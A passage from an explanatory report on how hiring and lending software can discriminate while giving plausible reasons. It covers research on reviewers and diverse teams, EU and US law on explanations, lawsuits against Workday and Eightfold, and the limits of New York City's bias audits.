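The employer should also record how often reviewers overrule the software, and for whom. Suppose a recruiter reinstates 40 of the 400 women (10%) and 30 of the 100 men (30%) whom the career-gap screener rejected. Now 64% of women and 93% of men advance, and the selection-rate ratio has risen slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that human review had made hiring a little fairer, and would miss that the recruiter reinstated rejected men at three times the rate of rejected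 women.

A high rate of overruling does not prove that reviewers are reviewing well, as Schoeffer and colleagues' results show. To test whether reviewers can tell good decisions from bad ones, an auditor can mix test cases into their normal work. Some would be applications that the software rejected but accepted when only the applicant's sex was changed, each shown with the software's usual explanation. Others would be sound rejections. If reviewers overrule both kinds at the same rate, they are not detecting the discrimination.

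## Diverse development teams as a safeguard

A reviewer who doesn't know that a university was a women's college can't recognise it as a proxy for sex. One proposed remedy is to have people from different backgrounds build and check the software. Someone who has taken time off to raise a child is likely to see that a rule against career gaps would disadvantage mothers, while a team whose members have all worked without a break might think the rule was only about recent experience.

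*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in South Korea, where many people look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. Getting into a leading university depends partly on family income and where the applicant grew up, even though looking down on these graduates seems like a judgement of merit. If hiring software marked them down for "academic background", they would have more reason than most to doubt the explanation.

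A diverse team might also suggest more factors to test. An automated search can miss a factor that nobody thought to propose, and choosing languages and hobbies that suggest an ethnic group required local knowledge in the Singapore study.

NIST, the American standards institute, says in its AI Risk Management Framework that a team with a diversity of "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds" should inform decisions about AI risks. The EU AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote diverse development teams and stakeholder participation. BSA, a software industry group, advises companies to include people with different perspectives and lived experiences, and to consult outsiders if the team lacks them.

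People who recommend diverse teams often treat three claims as one: that such teams build less biased systems, find more bias when they look for it, and judge explanations better. Researchers have partly tested the first two, but no published study appears to have tested whether a team's composition affects how well it audits explanations.

### An experiment with about 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write programs that predict people's maths scores from details on a job application. Most were taking a university machine learning course, and the other 60 were freelancers. The researchers describe the freelancers as 20% of the total, although 60 is 15% of 400. Each program predicted scores for 20,000 people whose real scores were available from an international test of adult skills.

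The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions:

- representative training data
- biased training data
- the same biased data, with a short reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the biased data and the reminder, with a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

According to the plan Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, the biased sample contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program trained on this sample would therefore tend to underrate women. To measure discrimination directly, the researchers also had the programs score matched pairs that differed only in sex.

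Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had it. A reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. Engineers who understood a technical paper did reduce bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

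Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased programs if they were women, belonged to a minority, or showed less bias on an implicit association test about gender and careers. This is evidence against the idea that an engineer's identity makes the code fairer, but it is weaker for Black and Latino engineers than for women. About 29% of the engineers were women, while only about 5% were Black or Latino. That 5% is roughly 20 people spread over four conditions, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

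### What averaging across groups can fix

The experiment did find one advantage of diversity. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially engineers of the same sex. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

Suppose two programs have errors with the same variance, σ², and the correlation between their errors is r. The variance of their average error is:

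σ²(1 + r)/2

If two programs' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points and their correlation is 0.8, averaging the two programs' predictions reduces the standard deviation to 9.5 points. With a correlation of 0.4, it falls to 8.4. These correlations are invented, and Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary gives no figure for the actual gain.

Averaging can't remove an error that both programs share. If both underrate women by 5 points, so does the average. A vote can make a shared bias worse. If 11 people each independently favour the man in 55% of close cases, a majority of them will favour him in 63%.

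*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compared how people and language models judged news headlines. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61%. Language models were much more likely than people to make the same mistakes, so combining their answers helped only slightly and often amplified their biases. Only a minority of the models showed a gender bias individually, but their combined answers were significantly biased.

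Cowgill and colleagues' experiment showed only that predictions became more accurate when averaged across groups, and the averages came from programs that engineers had written separately. A real team might do better if its members questioned each other's assumptions, or worse if they deferred to the most senior person. VentureBeat corrected its headline and article about the experiment after misinterpreting the findings, but the corrected version still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of compounding biases, which the experiment did not test.

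### Pairs choosing features for a loan system

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) put 54 software students into random pairs and asked each pair to prioritise 24 possible features of a loan system. Eight features promoted fairness, eight risked discrimination and eight were neutral. One risky feature would have singled out applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, so rejecting it meant noticing something close to a proxy.

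The researchers compared 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with 14 pairs in which both were heterosexual.

| Average per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total of these fair decisions (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

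The diverse pairs rejected about one more risky feature but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones. Overall, they made only 0.42 more fair decisions out of 16. Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was small. They also chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation after collecting the demographic data, because this gave two groups of similar size. The title's claim that diversity "promotes" fairness is much stronger than these results support.

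For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) conducted 25 interviews in four AI teams at a company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diversity helped them identify bias and consider how their systems would affect different people. These impressions can't establish that less diverse teams would have built more biased systems. The researchers also cite earlier work in which diversity led to misunderstandings and conflict that slowed decisions.

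### Who notices bias

There is better evidence that people's backgrounds affect what they notice. In the experiments in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), participants looked at faces used to train a system that recognises emotions. Race was correlated with emotion in the data. For example, all the unhappy faces might be Black. Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State, where one of the researchers works. In the final experiment, Black participants noticed it more than white participants, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Having Black members might therefore help a team find bias against Black people, but not other kinds of bias.

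People from an affected group don't always see more harm than outsiders do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated online content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian people did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), by contrast, women and non-white raters gave AI-generated images higher harm scores. A team that includes the affected group may judge harm differently, but an employer can't assume that it will flag more problems.

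The raters in these studies judged offensive or harmful content, which is often visible in the text, but a rejection letter that cites a career gap contains nothing offensive.

### Deciding whether a reason is plausible

The closest evidence about judging explanations comes from *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). Alexander, Li and colleagues had language models play people of different races, gender identities and political views in everyday situations. They then showed 500 American adults pairs of cases in which the simulated groups had behaved differently and asked which case more urgently needed a bias review.

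Some participants passed over a difference because it matched what they already believed about the group. In one case, every simulated non-binary person made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. A participant called this "believable", and the case ranked 276th out of 306. Others objected to results that contradicted a stereotype. When simulated men called caregivers more often than simulated women did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children.

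The same habit could make people accept a misleading explanation. Many people expect mothers to take time off work, so "career gap" may seem like a realistic reason to reject a woman rather than a sign of discrimination. A team whose members hold different expectations might be less likely to agree on such an explanation. But Alexander and colleagues' participants judged differences in behaviour, not explanations, so this remains a guess.

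Researchers could test this safeguard by giving randomly formed teams the same set of explanations, some faithful and others omitting a planted proxy for a protected trait. They would count how many omissions each team caught and how many faithful explanations it wrongly flagged. They should also test the members individually beforehand, to find out whether a diverse team benefits from discussion or only from including one person who already knows about the proxy.

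### Data, authority and expertise

The data mattered most in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, and hiring different engineers does not repair it. Supporters of diverse teams can reply that the engineers in the experiment had to use the data the researchers assigned them. In a company, people also decide what data to collect, whether the software should consider career gaps, and which kind of explanation to send. The experiment could not show whether diverse teams make those decisions better.

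Another objection is that a few people may do most of the work of finding bias, with no power to fix it. Kim and colleagues asked 20 students and graduates of Korea's regional universities to spend 45 minutes testing chatbots for prejudice against people like them. Their distress and awareness of stigma rose, and five reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants who seemed at risk of trauma. But participants also felt empowered by the work, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time.

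A company that asks its only Black engineer to check every product for racism imposes this burden on the same person repeatedly. If the engineer can't delay a release, the checks may not change the product. BSA's framework partly answers the objection, as it says companies should give staff the power to address risks or report them to someone more senior. An employer could also pay for the work, share it among more people and require a matched-pair test whenever someone raises a specific concern.

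Identity is also a poor substitute for expertise. A man who left work to care for a parent may understand career gaps better than a woman who never took a break. A labour economist may know how many men and women have gaps, which neither of them could learn from their own experience. NIST's list includes demographics, disciplines and experience, but a company could decide that its team is diverse while still lacking the knowledge it needs.

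### Consulting affected people and local experts

A development team is too small to include everyone its software might reject, but the company can also consult people it doesn't employ, including rejected applicants. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes how ordinary users detected racial bias in Twitter's image cropping, and notes that such efforts can work better than audits led by experts. Those users could upload pictures and compare the results, but Ruth sees only her own rejection. An employer that consults people like her therefore needs to show them results for whole groups or let them submit test applications.

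Local experts can help when software is used in a new country. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) asked people in India, South Korea and elsewhere to judge whether AI responses were safe and culturally appropriate where they live. India had 12 raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. Four people may well recognise that a surname or a school signals caste or religion, but they can't represent everyone who speaks their language.

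Both kinds of consultation are probably most useful before testing, when the auditor is deciding what to test. Suppose each of ten people has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular proxy. The chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) if their knowledge is independent, but still only 10% if they all know the same things.

The auditor should collect each person's suggestions separately before any discussion, so that the team doesn't talk anyone out of an unusual one. Alexander and colleagues also recommend keeping a record of dissenting views, because a combined ranking can hide the concerns of a minority. The auditor can then check each suggestion with matched pairs and compare how often it applies to real applicants in each group. Automated tests take little effort to run, so the auditor can include suggestions that most of the team finds implausible.

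## What the law requires of the reasons given

What Ruth can learn about why the software rejected her depends partly on where she lives, regardless of who built it. In the European Union, she can demand an explanation of a fully automated rejection. In the United States, an employer generally doesn't have to give her a reason, although a lender that turned her down would. An invented reason would breach these duties. It is harder to say whether a true but incomplete reason would, and even harder for Ruth to find out that she was given one.

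### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online credit refusals and recruitment without human intervention as examples.

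In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

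An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied. A Vienna court then asked an expert what CK needed. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which people receive the same value. So that she could check the answer, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

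The Court of Justice required less than this. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Giving her only a formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. An Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. The company also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it sent her.

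The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but false. If the software used Ruth's sex and the employer mentioned only her experience, she could not tell which of her data the software had used. Counterfactuals leave a company more room to select, because the judgment does not specify which of several true ones it should give. Even so, a true letter that mentions only Ruth's missing years of experience probably falls short if it hides the deduction for her career gap.

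The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let a person check that the explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice answered that question together with two others and did not require this. It did limit secrecy by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot give companies a general right to refuse access on trade-secret grounds.

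An employer that has a recruiter approve each rejection may still be bound by the GDPR duty if the recruiter simply follows the software's ranking. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk AI system. Hiring and consumer credit systems generally count as high-risk. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's "main elements". The article contains no method for identifying the main elements, so an employer might leave out a factor that changed only a few decisions, including Ruth's.

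It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules for hiring and credit systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's consolidated text of *Article 113*. Ruth could argue that the right already exists, while the employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. For now, the GDPR gives her a firmer basis for a request.

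Many systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules even after that date. Under the amended law, the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The amendments do make it easier to test for bias, because they let companies that use high-risk systems, as well as those that supply them, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. An employer could then compare its explanations across ethnic groups without guessing applicants' ethnicity from their names.

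### How American courts test an employer's reason

If Ruth sues an American employer for sex discrimination, it will have to give the court a reason for rejecting her. Courts commonly test that reason with a three-step method from the Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

1. Ruth shows that she applied, was qualified, and lost the job in circumstances that suggest discrimination. For example, the employer may have rejected her and kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
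2. The employer offers evidence of a lawful reason, such as too little experience. At this stage it does not have to persuade the court that this was the real reason.
3. Ruth tries to prove that the reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination. She might show that men with no more experience advanced, that the employer's explanation changed over time, or that it ignored its own criteria.

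Disproving the stated reason does not guarantee that Ruth will win. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a court may disbelieve the employer and still find no discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), it added that a false reason, combined with the evidence from the first step, can be enough to prove discrimination.

A true but incomplete reason is not a full defence to a sex discrimination claim. Since 1991, Title VII has made an employer liable if sex was a motivating factor, even when other factors contributed. If the employer proves that it would have rejected Ruth anyway, she cannot get damages or the job, but the employer has still broken the law. Age discrimination is harder to prove because the person suing must show that the employer would have decided differently if not for their age.

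Matched pairs suit this part of the law because they can show that Ruth's sex made the difference. The law also protects men and white applicants, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that they do not need more evidence than other applicants. This matters because several of the studies described earlier found models favouring women and Black applicants.

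Intent is difficult to assess in automated decisions. Courts developed the pretext test for human decision-makers, and many courts ask whether the decision-maker honestly believed the stated reason. A recruiter who trusts a language model's written rationale may honestly believe it. It is unclear when a court would treat the model's hidden bias as the employer's own.

### Claims that do not depend on the stated reason

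Ruth does not have to prove intent if she claims disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The claim concerns the practice's effects, so it can succeed even if every rejection letter is accurate.

To challenge the career-gap screener, Ruth would first show that it advances women at a much lower rate than men. If the software's parts cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole system as one practice. The employer must then prove that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, Ruth can win if she identifies an effective alternative that harms fewer women and the employer refuses to adopt it. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

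The federal government has turned against such claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, described earlier, gave a constitutional argument against the EEOC's guidelines.

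Neither document repeals the statute or binds the courts, so applicants can still sue. Private lawsuits were already the main route for challenging hiring software. Even before the order, the EEOC had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

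### The reasons a lender must give

Lenders have a stricter duty than employers. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that refuses a loan must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards.

The official commentary on Regulation B comes closer than the other rules here to requiring a faithful explanation. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the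 period was too short.

Which reasons count as "principal" can depend on the comparison group. The commentary lets a lender compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Either method can be reasonable, but they may rank the factors differently, much as the choice of background group changed Ruth's main reason in the SHAP example. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender with dozens of inputs could include a factor under one method and omit it under the other.

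The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, applied it to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complex to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that uses them must be able to validate their accuracy. In 2023, it said that lenders cannot just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason does not reflect the real one.

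Circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw them, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Anyone relying on the 2022 or 2023 circular should first check whether it has been withdrawn. The duty to give specific reasons applies either way, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, separately gives consumers a right to a clear explanation from lenders when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

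### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* could test how disparate-impact law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age, disability and sex. Workday denies this, and no court has found that its tools discriminated.

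The rulings so far concern who can sue and what evidence they can get. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its software, but not as an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age claim. In March 2026, she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts have ruled otherwise (HR Dive, 2026). In July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

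One disability claim closely resembles the career-gap example. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools use data such as gaps in employment and medical leave, which can stand in for illnesses such as cancer. Judge Lin allowed the claim to proceed in June 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She ruled only that the plaintiffs could include these allegations and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

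Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or identify protected characteristics. Even if that is true, it does not answer the proxy claim, because a tool can penalise a career gap without data on why the applicant had one.

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data they would need. In a May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership information for the data used to evaluate its models for bias. A year later the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, but it ordered the company to produce workforce reports about its own staff,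 since Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers to preserve the privilege. The court held that merely mentioning such testing in a fact sheet did not waive the privilege. The advice is sensible for a defendant, but a company that follows it could tell the public it tests for bias while keeping the results from the people it rejected.

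In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject the proposed class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

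That comparison is weak evidence either way, because most people who apply for a job get rejected or hear nothing. A better comparison would be between older and younger applicants' selection rates at both kinds of employer, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

If the case reaches a full trial, it could reveal more about the scores than any rejection letter. To defend scoring that disadvantages Black applicants, for example, Workday would need evidence that the score measures something relevant to the job. The case could also end on procedural grounds or in a settlement, without any public account of how the scores work.

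### Kistler v. Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns the information used to produce a score. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that Eightfold's hiring platform gathered data about them, including social media profiles and online activity, without the required disclosures or consent, and gave them no way to correct mistakes. The platform allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reads their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold has said it does not "scrape social media and the like", as Fisher Phillips reports in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

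The plaintiffs argue that the platform's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers credit files and background checks. This claim does not require them to prove discrimination. If they are right, an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors.

The case moved from state to federal court, and Eightfold asked the court in April 2026 to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. Some precedent supports reading the act narrowly. In 2015 a judge held that a LinkedIn tool for finding an applicant's possible references did not produce consumer reports, as Mintz explains in *LinkedIn's "Reference Searches"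 Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015). But that tool listed people to contact, whereas Eightfold's rates the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 guidance that the act could cover hiring scores, but withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

A win for the plaintiffs would probably reveal more about the data behind a score than about how the score was calculated. Ruth might discover that a vendor had the wrong dates for her last job or had labelled her an introvert, but not necessarily how much either entry lowered her score. The act gives people a right to see their files but exempts "risk scores or predictors" from that right, and it does not require vendors to explain how they weigh each input.

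### Reasons that nobody has to test

The GDPR and Regulation B both require a true account of the decision, but neither sets out a routine test of whether an explanation is true. The company normally writes the explanation, holds the records and decides whether to check one against the other. Ruth can complain to a European data protection authority, which can demand the model and the data, but she may have little reason to suspect a letter that sounds sensible. CK had reason to be suspicious because her score contradicted the refusal, but more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour, she was still trying to get a proper explanation.

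Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring companies to keep the exact version of the model and each application it judged. An official could then resubmit a sample of rejected applications, changing first the factor named in the letter and then protected attributes and their likely proxies. If Ruth's letter blamed her experience, but only removing her career gap changed the decision, the official would know the letter was misleading.

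Such a test would not help with the career-gap screener, because its explanations are accurate and could satisfy a duty to give reasons. In the United States, a disparate-impact claim can challenge the screener's rule, but federal agencies are under orders not to bring such claims. An applicant who sues instead needs the selection rates for women and men, which rejection letters do not include.

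## Regular bias audits, and what auditing explanations adds

New York City makes some employers publish those selection rates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year.

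### What Local Law 144 requires

If a tool accepts or rejects people, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate the selection rate and the selection-rate ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must post the results on its website, along with the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

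The rule sets no pass mark. In one of its examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would let the employer post that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor must compare the shares of each group that score above the median, even if the employer's cutoff is much higher. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 30/70, or 0.43.

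The audit does not test explanations. Employers must tell candidates in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, but the auditor does not have to check whether that information is accurate or read any rejection letters. An audit would report a ratio of 0.67 for the career-gap screener, without mentioning career gaps, and a ratio of 0.90 for the software that rejected 30 women over a sports club.

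### Few published audits, with many gaps

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports.

Employers with missing reports may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders usually can't check. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

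Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but published audits may not be typical. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a lawsuit based on a bad result could cost much more.

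*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier result than it looks, because each audit can report 20 or more ratios. If every ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of being low, 38% of audits with 20 ratios would have at least one low ratio.

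Missing data make many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a ratio could move if all these people belonged to one group. In the city's own example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), a ratio of 0.84, but the sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool instead selected all 250, Black applicants would have the higher rate.

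In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios fell below 0.8.

Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. The rule allows test data when an employer has too few real decisions, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so its ratios could not show anything about how the tool treats people.

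The city has done little to enforce the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper (2026). According to a technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department found one problem among 32 companies it reviewed, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

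DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also has a larger budget and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

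### How pooling hides a disparity

The rule lets an auditor combine data on applicants for different jobs and at different employers. The table shows how this can hide a disparity that exists in every job.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 400 of 500 (80%) | 525 of 875 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 150 of 500 (30%) | 25 of 125 (20%) | 0.67 |
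| Both combined | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1.00 |

Women are selected at a lower rate than men for both jobs, but most women apply for the one that is easier to get. The two effects cancel out, so the combined ratio is perfect.

Pooling data can also hide bias at a single employer. Suppose Ruth's employer selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. The other employers in its pool select 4,950 of 9,900 men and 4,851 of 9,900 women. The pool's ratio is 0.98, and Ruth's employer may post that figure as its own audit, provided it contributed its data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a posted audit came from the employer that posted it.

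Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this problem in real decisions. They obtained data from December 2018 to December 2022 on about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games designed by the vendor pymetrics, whose models then recommended some applicants to the employer.

Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90, so a pooled audit would have flagged nothing. The vendor's researchers had reached the same conclusion from aggregate results.

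Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had an adverse impact, and the equivalent shortfall was 29,320 applications.

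The models did not use names or CVs, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The results don't show that any employer broke the law, because Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the scores predicted job performance or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. The results also cover only one vendor's game-based tests from several years ago, so they don't show how common such disparities are in software that reads CVs. But they are strong evidence that pooled audits can miss disparities that affect thousands of people.

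Combining several stages of hiring can have a similar effect. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of those hired, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.93. Checking each stage revealed five disparities, including a ratio of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs.

Testing each job separately can miss real differences when the samples are small. Suppose software selects 58% of a large group of white applicants for a job with only 30 Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate would have to fall to about 40%, a ratio of 0.7, before the difference became statistically significant. The auditor can reduce this problem by calculating the gap within each job and averaging the gaps. In the table above, the gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the simple average is 15 points rather than zero. Gaps in opposite directions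 would still cancel out, so the auditor should also report the result for each job.

### Audit duties elsewhere

California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, do not require a bias audit, but if someone sues, the court can consider whether and how recently the employer tested for bias, and how it responded to the results. Employers must also keep the data from their automated decisions for four years.

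Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included yearly impact assessments, but postponed it before it took effect. Employers there should check the current text rather than summaries of the original.

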